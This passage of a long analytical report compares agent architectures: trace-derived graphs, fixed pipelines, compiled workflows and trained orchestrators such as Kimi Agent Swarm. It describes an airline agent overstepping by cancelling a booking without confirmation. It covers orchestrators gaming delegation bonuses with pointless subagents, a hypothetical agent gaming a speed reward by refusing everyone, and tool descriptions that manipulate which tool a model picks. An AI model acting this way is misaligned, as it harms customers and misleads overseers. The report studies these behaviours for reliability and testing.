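On four larger benchmarks, the method had the best average rank of eight approaches, though its lead over two of them could be due to chance. David and colleagues also give a good reason not to infer causes from a graph of common steps. In one benchmark, 80% of failed runs repeated work from an earlier step, but so did 92% of successful ones.

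### How many runs are enough

Fournier and colleagues give two formulas for the number of runs an analyst needs. The first is for estimating how often runs take a branch. Suppose the true share is *p*. In *n* independent runs, the standard error of the observed share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of the time the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Setting that margin equal to *E* and solving for *n* gives

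*n* = *Z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²,

where *Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The hardest case is an even split. With *p* = 0.5 and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 1.96² × 0.25/0.05² = 384.16, so the analyst needs 385 runs.

The second formula gives the number of runs needed to see a rare branch at least once. The chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the analyst wants this to be below 5%. For a branch that 1% of runs take, 0.99^298 is just above 0.05 and 0.99^299 is just below it, so the analyst needs 299 runs.

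Only runs that reach the split provide data about it. In the calculator study, 122 of the 290 did, which left a margin of 5.66 points and, by the second formula, about a 29% chance of missing a branch taken 1% of the time. Fournier and colleagues calculate that meeting both standards at that split would require 418 more runs of the whole system. They judged the existing margin good enough for a toy example. A real agent has many splits, and fewer runs reach the deeper ones.

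Seeing every arrow takes more runs than seeing one. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built directly-follows graphs from twelve public collections of agent runs. They prove that if a graph has *r* arrows and each appears in a run with probability at least *p*, then (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ) independent runs are enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ. For the 51 arrows they found for SWE-agent, a coding agent, with *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 693 runs. The guarantee doesn't cover arrows that appear in fewer than 1% of runs, which may well be the ones a safety reviewer cares about.

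Analysts can also estimate how much a log is missing by counting what appears in it only once, as ecologists do to estimate the number of unseen species. Five of the ten arrows in the refund graph appeared only once, so more runs would probably add more arrows. But *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) warns that a small sample may contain no events that occur only once, and so look complete. For example, the first two refund runs were identical, so every arrow appeared twice and the graph was a straight line with no branches.

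### Changes in inputs, models and tools

These formulas assume that later runs come from the same source as earlier ones. The 290 calculator runs support claims about only one arithmetic expression. An expression with parentheses might send work to the decomposer and produce a different graph. Similarly, a refund log from a quiet month might not represent runs during a holiday sale.

Replacing the model can change the graph of a run even if the harness stays the same. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a type of graph called Graphectory. Each distinct action is one node, so repeated actions show up as loops, and each node has a phase: finding the bug, patching it or validating the patch. The paper uses these graphs to analyze 4,000 attempts by two coding agents, each with four models, to fix real software bugs. On one bug, SWE-agent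 with the model Devstral took 15 steps, edited the file several times and ran a test. With DeepSeek-V3, it took nine steps, edited once and submitted without running a test. Both fixes worked. The strategies also varied with the difficulty of the bug.

In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) turned this method into a browser tool and released graphs for the 3,973 attempts that left a non-empty trace. A raw trace averages 35,664 lines and a graph about 35 nodes, each linked to the original text. With SWE-agent as the harness, the average graph has 15 nodes for DeepSeek-V3 and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. In a small trial, five people got 21 of 25 questions about traces right with the viewer and two of 25 with a command-line tool. But everyone used the command-line tool first, and Jyu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions suited a visual search.

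Cho and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. They pooled runs by four models on a set of simulated customer-service tasks and built a single graph that could replay each model's runs perfectly. They infer that the harness shapes the structure more than the model does. The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because a graph built from all four models' runs already contains arrows from each. Their comparison of separately built graphs is better evidence, as the models shared a backbone of 80–92% of the transitions. The two findings are compatible, because a harness with a few tools may allow much the same arrows whatever the model, while the models differ in how often they follow each arrow and how long they continue. Without those frequencies, the refund graph would not be of much use to the shop.

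A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through OpenAI's API, with two months between the tests and no change in the model's name. The two tests gave opposite answers on whether harmful or helpful behavior was more common when conversations ran long.

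Small changes to tools matter too. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing. When they added a sentence to one description saying that the tool was the most effective and that the model should call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used that tool over seven times as often as the other. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in the list in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be less affected. A tool's behavior can also change without a new version number. *ProbeID* (2026) reports that in repeated tests of tools on 16 servers, the behavior of seven tools drifted while every server's recorded version number stayed the same. A team that dates its graph by version numbers alone could miss all of these changes.

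### What past runs imply about the next one

The main objection to the view is that traces record past runs and don't limit what the next run can do. Cho and colleagues concede part of this. They recover a graph of the observed runs, not of the process that generated them. By a theorem from 1967, nobody can in general identify that process from observed runs alone. El Yadouni and Li ran into the same gap in practice when they turned traces of one kind of payment request into a mostly fixed program and tested it on requests they had held back. It passed 15 of 21 tests. The failures came from a request that needed a branch none of the other runs had taken, where the program stopped and asked for help instead of guessing.

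One reply is that records do give a statistical bound. If the shop sees 299 independent runs and none refunds before checking, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. That still allows up to 1,000 such refunds in 100,000 requests. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs, and it would still have no assurance about any particular run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show that developers can sometimes predict rare behavior across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. To do so, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response and extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities. But such a forecast depends on future queries resembling the tested ones, and a customer who wants an undeserved refund has a reason to send an unusual query.

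Engineers can generate the missing runs instead of waiting for them to happen. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentEval, which recovers a graph through the chat window alone, without access to the code, prompts or tool calls. A language model plays the customer for 12 to 16 short conversations. It then labels each of the agent's replies, for example as "request confirmation", so that differently worded replies count as the same activity. AgentEval then counts how often one activity follows another, as in the refund example. The graph for an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 arrows.

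AgentEval then uses the graph to choose new tests. It goes through the nodes, replays the conversation that led to each one where necessary, and does something the earlier runs hadn't, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked. Across four customer-service agents and five repetitions, Lin and colleagues confirmed by hand that 43 of these test runs had exposed real faults. In one, a customer asked to cancel an $8,872 booking and changed their mind in the next message, but the agent had already canceled it without asking for confirmation. The method can't detect a fault that leaves the conversation unchanged, such as a tool that silently alters the amount of a refund.

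Tests like these add runs to the record, including some that ordinary customers might take years to produce, but the record still doesn't guarantee what the system will do. In the calculator case, it took traces to discover that the manager was doing arithmetic, because nobody could have known it from the specification. Once the developers knew, a check that refused every tool call from the manager would have stopped this for all inputs and all models, which no number of further traces could do.

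## The view that code should fix the order of steps

Some engineers avoid unpredictable routes by fixing the order of steps in code when they know the steps in advance. They call a model only for the steps that need one, such as interpreting a customer's complaint. The arrows in an architecture diagram of such a system still show the order in which the program runs its steps, as they do in diagrams of conventional software.

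The refund pipeline has two routes instead of 5,461. As with the gate, every refund comes after an approval. Both routes also end with an email to the customer, so every customer gets one unless there's a crash, whereas the gate couldn't make the agent send one.

The pipeline is also much easier to test. An engineer can run it twice, replacing the policy check first with a stand-in that always returns yes and then with one that always returns no. Apart from crashes and timeouts, those two runs cover every order of steps, and the results hold until somebody edits the code. With the loop, the shop needed 299 clean runs to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs refund before checking, and it would have to start again with a new model. If a language model does the policy check, the shop still has to measure how often it is wrong, but it can do that using past orders with known answers, without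 running the rest of the system.

### Scripts and models side by side

Will Larson's series *Building an internal agent* describes a system he worked on at the company Imprint. Engineers there posted pull requests (proposed code changes) in a Slack channel for review, and often nobody marked the ones that had already been merged. Larson gave the job of marking them to a model with tools. It was prompted to fetch the last ten messages, extract the GitHub link from each message that had exactly one, look up the pull request's status, and add a "merged" emoji if it was merged or closed. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked pull requests that hadn't been merged, and then nobody looked at them.

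The prompt already had the steps in the right order, and Larson doesn't say which one went wrong. But none of them needs much judgment. GitHub reports the status, and a line of code can compare it with "merged".

Larson's team added a setting to the system. With `coordinator: llm`, the default, the model chooses the tool calls. With `coordinator: script`, a Python script determines them, and engineers review it like any other code. The script can use the same tools and can start a subagent where it needs a model. Every new workflow (Larson uses the word for both kinds) starts as model-driven, and the team rewrites as scripts the ones that prove too slow or unreliable. Claude Code can almost always turn the prompt into a script in one attempt. Larson gives no error rates or costs, so this is evidence that one team found the approach worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how much the team gained.

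*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compares two frameworks on one small task. GPT-4o mini had to plan a four-day trip to New York on a $500 budget. In LangGraph, where the developer wrote the order of the steps, this took four model calls and 138 input tokens. In CrewAI, where a planner agent delegated the work at run time, it took seven calls and 2,677 input tokens. Delegation doesn't explain the whole gap, because part of it comes from CrewAI calling the model again after every tool result.

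### Agentless and what came after

In 2024 a fixed pipeline did well at a task that seems badly suited to one, fixing bugs in unfamiliar software. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, built a system in which the model never chooses the next step:

1. *Localize.* The model picks suspicious files from a tree of file names, with help from a text search. It then picks classes and functions from an outline of those files, and finally the places to edit.
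2. *Repair.* The model writes 40 candidate patches, ten for each of four sampled sets of edit locations.
3. *Validate.* The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Code runs these and the project's existing tests, filters the patches by the results, and submits the most common one left.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from GitHub, Agentless solved 32% at an average cost of $0.70 per issue, using GPT-4o. That was the best result of any open-source system. The SWE-agent loop, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 23% at $1.62 per issue. Several closed commercial systems solved more than Agentless, and the best of them reached 43%. The open-source agent Moatless solved fewer, about a quarter, but for under $0.20 per issue.

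Xia and colleagues argued that agents of the time were easily confused, were poor at noticing their own mistakes, and took 30 or 40 turns that were hard to debug. Most of this was an argument about the models of 2024, and it is now much weaker. Claude Opus 5 was first in September 2026, with 97%, on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 human-checked issues. It ran in mini-SWE-agent, which the maintainers of SWE-bench describe as a simple ReAct loop with a bash shell. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. The 97% isn't comparable with Agentless's 32%, since both the issues and the models differ, but it shows that a good model can fix this kind of bug without a preset order of steps.

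The rigid order also had drawbacks. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if all of Agentless's patches fail validation, the system can't go back and locate the bug again. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of longer tasks, used SWE-agent for its main results because Agentless had trouble with changes that span several files.

Fixed pipelines have survived partly as a way to train models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified Agentless to train and evaluate models on software tasks. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) first trains a model on Agentless's separate skills and then moves it to a free loop, which the paper describes as having more potential but being harder to learn, because the reward comes only at the end of a long run. Some fixed structure may also help at run time. *XFlow* (2026) reports that adding an executable protocol to mini-SWE-agent raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score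 on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 79.8%, or 12 more issues out of 500.

I think the case for a fixed order is now strongest for tasks like Larson's, where people already know the steps, and it doesn't depend on models being bad at choosing them.

### Graph Harness

A person wrote Agentless's sequence of steps once, for all bugs. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes Graph Harness, a design in which a planner writes a new graph for each task and ordinary code then executes it.

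The planner can be a language model, a template or a mix of the two. It turns the request into a plan

Π = (*id*, *version*, *V*, *E*, σ, κ),

where *V* is the set of steps and *E* the dependencies between them. σ gives each step its action, its retry policy and a rating of its side effects, and κ states what the whole plan must produce. No step may depend on itself, even indirectly. Before the run starts, code rejects plans with such cycles, with unreachable steps or with inconsistent joins.

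The scheduler then repeatedly finds the steps whose dependencies have finished, called the ready set, and starts them. A step with an `all_of` join waits for all its predecessors, and one with an `any_of` join needs only one to succeed. In Wei's example, a bug fix, the system searches two modules, reads both, analyzes them, tries two alternative patches while updating the documentation, runs the tests and writes a report. Wei counts six rounds of scheduling, compared with 11 turns for a loop that takes one step at a time.

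During a run, the scheduler may change the status of a step, such as from "running" to "executed", and may skip one patch once the other has worked. It may not add, remove or reconnect steps. Those changes require a new version of the plan, so the log always shows which version each action followed.

Each step has a time limit and a limit on retries. When a step fails, a separate recovery layer first runs it again, then changes the step's configuration, and only then asks the planner for a new version of the plan. The layer can't skip a stage, and a language model may help diagnose the failure but can't override the order. Wei sketches a proof that every step of a valid plan ends in bounded time. The proof covers only one version of a plan, though, and the escalation order doesn't by itself limit how many versions the planner can write.

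Wei has argued for this design but not tested it. Wei calls the paper a position paper and proposes a seven-group experiment to separate the benefit of planning from that of the graph, but reports no results. The comparison of six rounds with 11 turns assumes that the planner makes no mistakes. The specification also seems to contradict itself. It excludes running rival attempts in parallel and stopping after the first success, yet the `any_of` join does this with the two patches.

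Wei also surveyed 70 open-source agent projects. About 60% used an agent loop and about 5% an explicit graph, while the rest used event-driven systems, state machines or hybrids. Wei calls the selection subjective and says that reclassifying 12 borderline projects could shift a category by up to ten points, twice the graph category's share. The project counts are also inconsistent. The heading for agent loops gives 41 projects and the main text gives 42, but the published list has 50 names, eight of which also appear in another category. Despite these problems, the survey shows that loops were common in this sample and explicit graphs were rare. This is consistent with Barbaste and colleagues, who found no agent frameworks in the production harnesses they read.

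Wei's findings provide little evidence that graphs work better. Wei saw runaway retry loops in three of the four graph-based projects and in none of the seven state machines, though these are very small samples. Wei blames the loops on flexible control flow, which is one reason Graph Harness freezes the graph during a run.

### Compiling past runs into code

Developers can also take the order of steps from runs that have already succeeded. El Yadouni and Li designed TraceCompiler for this. It groups traces of the same kind of request, then removes retries, documentation lookups and results that no later step used. It orders the remaining calls by the values they pass to one another, then classifies each argument as a constant, a value from the user's request, a copy of an earlier result, a value computable from an earlier result, or a value that requires judgment. The finished program calls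 a model only for arguments that require judgment.

In their main example, three traces of requests for money on the payment app Venmo contained 34 calls, and the compiled version needed 11. The model still had to decide where to look up the person, because two runs had used the user's Venmo friends, the third had used the phone's contacts, and the traces didn't show how to choose. In the test where the program passed 15 of 21 checks, El Yadouni and Li replaced this model call with handwritten rules, so the score doesn't measure the compiler alone. For a second task, the traces didn't show whether to add songs to a playlist or remove them, and TraceCompiler correctly produced no program.

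El Yadouni and Li didn't measure the cost of compiling, so they claim no overall saving. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a similar compiler on three everyday tasks: following artists, changing alarms and deleting old songs. The compiled workflows solved all 30 new cases, and the original agent solved 29. The median run cost $0.000023 instead of $0.002276 and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. The workflow for deleting songs made no model calls.

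Compiling recovers its cost after *C*/(*a* − *r*) runs, where *C* is the cost of the traces and the compilation, *a* is the cost of an agent run and *r* is the cost of a compiled run. For the song task this is $0.126/($0.004111 − 0) ≈ 30.6, or 31 whole runs. The other two tasks needed 41 and 50 runs. Checking the compiled program can also add time. *PreAct* (2026), which compiles the runs of agents that operate a computer through its screen, replays every new program before storing it. This adds 162% to the time of the first run on Android tasks and 217% on desktop tasks.

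These savings apply to requests that recur in nearly the same form. Every instruction in García-Carrasco and colleagues' test cases had already appeared in the traces with different data. When the compiler was given only one trace, it treated the details of that request as the general procedure, and the resulting alarm workflow solved four in ten cases and the song workflow two in ten. Giving the compiler three traces fixed this problem.

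The compiler is a language model, and it produced different graphs from the same traces. Three compilations of the artist task had 20, 15 and 19 steps, and all three solved every test case. Two teams with identical logs could therefore publish different diagrams, each accurate for its own program.

### Choices that move inside a box

Critics of fixed order can point out that customers don't label their messages "refund request". The shop therefore needs a router in front of the pipeline, and the router will probably be a language model:

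```
request -> ROUTER (model)
    refund   -> look up order -> POLICY CHECK (model) -> allowed?
                    yes -> issue refund -> email customer -> end
                    no  -> email customer -> end
    exchange -> exchange pipeline -> end
    other    -> member of staff
```

The code fixes which steps follow each label, but a learned model still chooses the label. The table shows which uncertainties this removes from the refund branch and which remain.

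| Uncertainty | In the loop | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Will the policy check come before the refund? | Depends on the model | Yes, by code |
| Will the customer get an email? | Depends on the model | Yes, by code |
| Is this a refund request? | Implicit in the model's tool calls | Inside the router |
| Does the policy allow a refund? | Inside the check, if the model obeys it | Inside the check |
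| What happens if the order database times out? | The model improvises | Whatever a programmer wrote |

Suppose the router is right 98% of the time, the policy check is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then right for 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of refund requests. In the other 6.9%, at least one is wrong, but those runs still follow the diagram.

A learned choice can be very reliable when the options are few and clear. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model matches each user request to a step in a state machine, and its choice was the scripted step on 99.7% to 100% of turns. If errors were independent, a 99.7% rate would still leave a mismatch in about 6% of 20-turn conversations. The shop can at least test its router separately, as it can the policy check.

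Tool use inside a fixed graph can be uncertain too. Orogat and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a tool in one step of a LangGraph system. The model never called the tool when the instructions described it as optional, but did when they named it as the way to get prices. Claude Opus 5 called the tool in both cases. A developer can remove this uncertainty by making the tool call a separate step. But a developer can also put a whole agent in one box, as Larson's scripts allow, and the box then contains every route the agent's loop can take. The diagram is still correct, but a reader can predict less from it when its boxes leave more to a model.

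### Graphs written for one task

A diagram of Graph Harness that a developer could publish in advance would show a planner, a scheduler and a recovery layer. In Yue and colleagues' terms, this diagram is a template, and the graph that orders the steps doesn't exist until a request arrives. If the planner omits the refund's dependence on the policy check, the scheduler can issue the refund before the check and still be following the plan correctly. Wei's design checks a step's output after the step has run, which is too late for a payment, but it can also hold risky steps for a person's approval.

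This still improves on the loop, because the whole plan is available before the first step. The shop could add a check that rejects any plan in which a refund doesn't depend on a policy check for the same order.

Making a new plan for each request also gives up much of the saving. In one of García-Carrasco and colleagues' comparisons, a model read all the traces and wrote a new program for every request. It solved all 30 cases, but its average cost was 425 times that of the compiled workflows.

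### Requests nobody planned for

A customer might want a refund for one item and an exchange for another, or might have received the order as a gift and not know its number. The pipeline has no branch for either case. The Venmo program failed this way on a request that needed the phone's contacts. Wei accepts that Graph Harness doesn't suit open-ended research, or an outage where the repair depends on what the investigation finds.

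Compiled programs can also stop fitting a task they once handled. An agent that reads a service's documentation on every run may adapt when the service changes, but El Yadouni and Li warn that a compiled program, which skips that reading, may silently do the wrong thing.

The shop can send unexpected requests to its staff, which keeps the diagram accurate but automates less. It can instead send them to an agent, as TraceCompiler's design does with any request that doesn't closely match a compiled program. Those requests can again take any of the 5,461 routes, and the shop needs the refund gate as much as it did before it built the pipeline.

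## The view that the trained routing policy is the real design

*Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, describes Agent Swarm as an organization that "isn't designed by humans. It designs itself." It traces the product to an employee's Python program for collecting daily stock information, which was a fixed pipeline with a growing number of if-else branches. She stopped at line 100 because she realized she was coding a multi-agent system by hand.

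That is advertising, but a serious position lies behind it. The refund shop took a general-purpose model and gave it tools and instructions. Moonshot trained a model specifically to choose when to start subagents and what work to give them. Its engineers influenced those choices through the training tasks and the reward, and the result is in the model's weights. On this view, a system's design is whatever determines what the system does, so the weights and the reward are the design. A reader who sees a box labelled "orchestrator" learns only that a model assigns the work.

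The view is strongest when a developer wants to change how the system behaves. To make a conventional program do more work in parallel, an engineer would change the code, and the diagram would change with it. Moonshot's engineers pursued the same goal by changing a reward, which left the diagram unchanged.

### Agent Swarm

The main source on the system is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team. Besides search, browser and code tools, the orchestrator has two tools for delegation. `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt, and `assign_task` takes a subagent's name and a task description. Each subagent works in its own context and returns a single message.

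```
request -> orchestrator
orchestrator -> search | browser | code | create_subagent | assign_task
assign_task -> subagent
subagent -> search | browser
subagent -> orchestrator
orchestrator -> end
```

The orchestrator writes the subagents' system prompts during the run, so nobody can label the subagent boxes in a diagram in advance. In one example, a user supplied 32 recordings of a video game, 24 hours in all, and asked for a web page about them. The orchestrator created one subagent for each video. After reading their results, it created nine more to cut short clips.

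Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5*, a company post. Kimi K2.6 raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps in April. The product now runs on Kimi K3, and its help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, still gives the K2.6 figures. These are the company's maximums and don't show what a typical request uses.

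### A temporary reward for delegating

Moonshot trains the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Only the orchestrator learns, because the subagents are frozen. They run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers like the output of any other tool. The Kimi Team says it froze them because a final answer can be correct even if some subagents did their jobs badly, or wrong even if some did them well.

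The reward for a solution *y* to a task *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf(*x*, *y*).

The first term is a bonus for starting subagents, the second is a bonus for subtasks that subagents complete, and the last is for how well the system did the task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over training.

The first bonus is meant to prevent what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which an orchestrator that could work in parallel defaults to working as a single agent. The help page instead describes it as handing everything to one subagent. In both cases, the work is done one step after another. An orchestrator that is still bad at delegating may score worse when it delegates, so training can steer it away from delegation before it learns to delegate well. The second bonus is needed because an orchestrator could easily collect the first by starting many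 subagents without dividing the work sensibly, which the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism.

Moonshot hasn't published the weights or their schedule, so the numbers below are invented to show the effect. Suppose each bonus is worth either 0 or 1.

| Behavior | *r*_perf | *r*_parallel | *r*_finish | Reward early (λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1) | Reward late (λ₁ = λ₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
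| Delegates clumsily | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Starts subagents that never finish | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Delegates well | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Early in training, even clumsy delegation earns more reward than working alone, so the orchestrator practices delegating. By the end, delegation earns more only if it produces better answers. If the bonuses stayed at 0.1, training would keep rewarding delegation even when working alone gave a better result.

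### Critical steps

The Kimi Team also limits how long a run may take, and it measures length in "critical steps" instead of total steps. A run consists of stages. In each one, the orchestrator either calls a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work at the same time. The count for a stage is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus those of the slowest subagent in the group:

CriticalSteps = Σ_*t* ( *S*_main(*t*) + max_*i* *S*_sub,*i*(*t*) ).

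Suppose a search needs 40 steps of work.

| Division of the work | Total subagent steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four subagents at once, 10 steps each | 40 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Four at once, taking 34, 2, 2 and 2 steps | 40 | 1 + 34 = 35 |
| Four in turn, 10 steps each | 40 | 4 × (1 + 10) = 44 |
| Four at once, 10 steps each, plus 20 pointless ones taking 2 steps each | 80 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

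A limit of 20 critical steps would allow the first division and rule out the second and third, so the orchestrator has to learn to split work evenly. The last row shows a gap in this measure, because pointless subagents add no critical steps if they finish before the slowest useful one. They can also earn the second bonus if they complete their subtasks. Both bonuses eventually go to zero, which removes the incentive to start pointless subagents.

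The training tasks also influence the learned policy. The Kimi Team wrote tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as wide searches, long sets of documents and large batches of downloads. The task descriptions don't tell the model to work in parallel, but the description of the `assign_task` tool advises launching several agents at once "whenever possible". The model's habit of working in parallel therefore doesn't come only from the reward.

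### The same agents before and after training

A chart in the technical report shows accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rising during training. This supports the claim that one diagram can describe a system whose runs change greatly. But Moonshot's benchmark results compare the swarm with a single agent, not a trained orchestrator with an untrained one. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the single agent scored 60.6% and the swarm 78.4%. A single agent that cleared its history whenever its context grew too long scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The help page gives much lower figures for the same benchmark, 15.9% and 33.3%, and doesn't explain how Moonshot measured them.

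Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, offer a cleaner test, using a system with no orchestrator. Three small models play Minecraft as a Logger, a Miner and a Smith, and try to make an iron pickaxe. At every turn each agent bids, and the highest bidder acts. Reinforcement learning trains both the bids and the actions. Before training, the Logger took about 80% of the turns at step 120 of a game. After training, it took 45%, and the Miner's share rose from about 10% to 40%. Training didn't change the list of agents or the bidding rule.

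Xu and colleagues then combined trained and untrained behavior. These are the average rewards over 32 game worlds:

| | Untrained actions | Trained actions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained bids | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bids | 21.5 | 41.5 |

In the right-hand column, the agents have the same skills and only the bidding differs, yet the reward rises by about half. With the same trained actions and a fixed rotation of turns, the reward was 23.8. The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard errors are between four and six points, and these are small models in a game. Still, this is good evidence that learning which agent should act next can matter as much as what each agent can do.

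### Five decisions that an orchestrator can learn

"Orchestration" covers several decisions, and a developer may train some and not others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the training methods and distinguishes five decisions. The refund shop examples are this report's own.

| Decision | In the refund shop | An approach in Zhang's survey |
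|---|---|---|
| When to start a subagent | Does this complaint need a separate investigation? | Temporary bonuses, as in Agent Swarm |
| Whom to give the work to | The subagent that checks photographs, or the one that reads policies? | Train a second model to score the orchestrator's choices |
| What to communicate | The whole order history, or only the last message? | Replace one message and estimate how the result changes |
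| How to combine results | One subagent finds damage and another doesn't | Train a main agent that reads the subagents' summaries |
| When to stop | Is another check worth the delay? | None |

Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. In the systems surveyed, a run ends when an outside check recognizes the answer or after a fixed number of steps. The survey covers 84 works that Zhang selected by hand, up to May 4, 2026, so such a method could exist outside that pool. An orchestrator rewarded for correct answers will learn something about stopping indirectly, because stopping too early produces wrong answers.

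Two later papers come closer to filling the gap. Xu and colleagues trained a team of agents for a robot-navigation task, in which one agent, the Stopper, decides when to stop. However, the Stopper judges whether the robot has reached its destination, not whether more work is worth doing. In *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator chooses after each round whether to continue or answer, but the training targets other choices and leaves this one to develop implicitly.

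It is also hard to train a model to decide well when to start a subagent. If the refund agent starts a subagent and then resolves the complaint, that run doesn't show whether it would have succeeded alone. Zhang points out that ordinary training runs don't supply the comparison, since each run follows only one path. Agent Swarm's bonuses avoid the need for this comparison by rewarding delegation directly for a while.

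Both later papers create the missing comparison. Xu and colleagues restore the game to an earlier turn, lower the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts instead, and play to the end. They then train the agent toward whichever bid led to the higher total. E3-Orch does something similar with plans. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, or milestone, writes a graph of subtasks for it, assigns them to frozen agents, and checks the results before setting the next milestone. During training, the system returns to a chosen point, generates a different milestone or plan from the same history, and reruns everything after it.

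E3-Orch's reward also differs from Agent Swarm's. It has terms for success, for low cost compared with the alternatives from the same point, and for valid plans that can run. The success term accounts for the amount of evidence, so a plan that succeeded in its only continuation scores 0.83, while one that succeeded in all four of its continuations scores 0.996. Liu, Luo and colleagues report scores 0.7 to 3.8 points above the strongest competing method across seven benchmarks.

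A diagram of either system wouldn't show which of the five decisions somebody trained, or what counted as a good choice.

### Ten orchestrators in one framework

Another way to test the view is to keep the framework the same and replace the model. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models on 400 problems in eight kinds of task, including batch downloading, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. The orchestrator is not allowed to call the task's tools or answer by itself. It has to create subagents, choose a model for each from a shared pool, and combine their results.

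Average scores ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30b-a3b, a small model, to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. All ten models tested used the same harness, task tools and pool of subagent models. The same architecture diagram would therefore describe both the lowest-scoring system and the highest, which scored twice as well.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, on average. But its speedup, the time the work would take one piece after another divided by the time it actually took, was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest speedup with only a moderate number. Gao and colleagues infer that the structure of the work matters more than the number of subagents, and that good orchestrators avoid needless waiting and repeated work. For example, if ten subagents start together, and nine take one minute each while the other takes ten, the 19 minutes of work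 still takes ten minutes to finish.

Kimi K2.5 also came ninth of the ten in average score, at 32.8, although it was second on two of the three tasks that test delegation. Its low average counts somewhat against the view that training an orchestrator is enough, since it is the only model compared whose developer has described such training in detail. But SwarmBench isn't a fair test of that training. Moonshot trained the model to direct versions of itself, with its own tools, and let it search and run code directly. SwarmBench took those tools away and had it direct other companies' models.

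Zhang argues that a harness determines both what a model sees and what it can do, so the same training through a different harness in effect produces a different policy. SwarmBench suggests that a policy may also not carry over well when a trained model is moved to a different harness. The claim that the design is in the weights therefore needs qualifying, because the weights produce a particular pattern of delegation only together with a particular harness, and the diagram describes part of that harness.

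### What a document about the training would leave out

People who value documentation can reply that a developer could write all of this down, and Moonshot has already written down much of it. The technical report includes the definitions of both delegation tools, the orchestrator's system prompt, the step limits for each benchmark, the form of the reward and the formula for critical steps. An engineer could put the main points in a note beside the orchestrator box. The refund gate's guarantee also holds for a trained orchestrator.

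Documenting the reward would be useful in its own right. Suppose the shop trains its gated refund agent with a reward for closing requests in as few steps as possible. The gate blocks unapproved refunds but not emails, so the model could learn to email every customer a refusal immediately. A reader might well predict this from the reward, but not from the diagram.

Part of the routing policy can also be in plain text. In the video game example, the orchestrator wrote in its reasoning that a file named AGENTS.md calls for parallel subagents on large videos. If that reasoning is accurate, a written rule prompted the most impressive delegation in the technical report. Gao and colleagues changed orchestrators' behavior with text alone. They had a language model summarize earlier runs as advice on dividing work and on the strengths of each subagent model, then added the advice to the orchestrator's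 context. GPT-5.4's score on diagnosing software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4. When they gave the same advice to four other models, 14 of 16 results improved. The advice came from runs on the same benchmark, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

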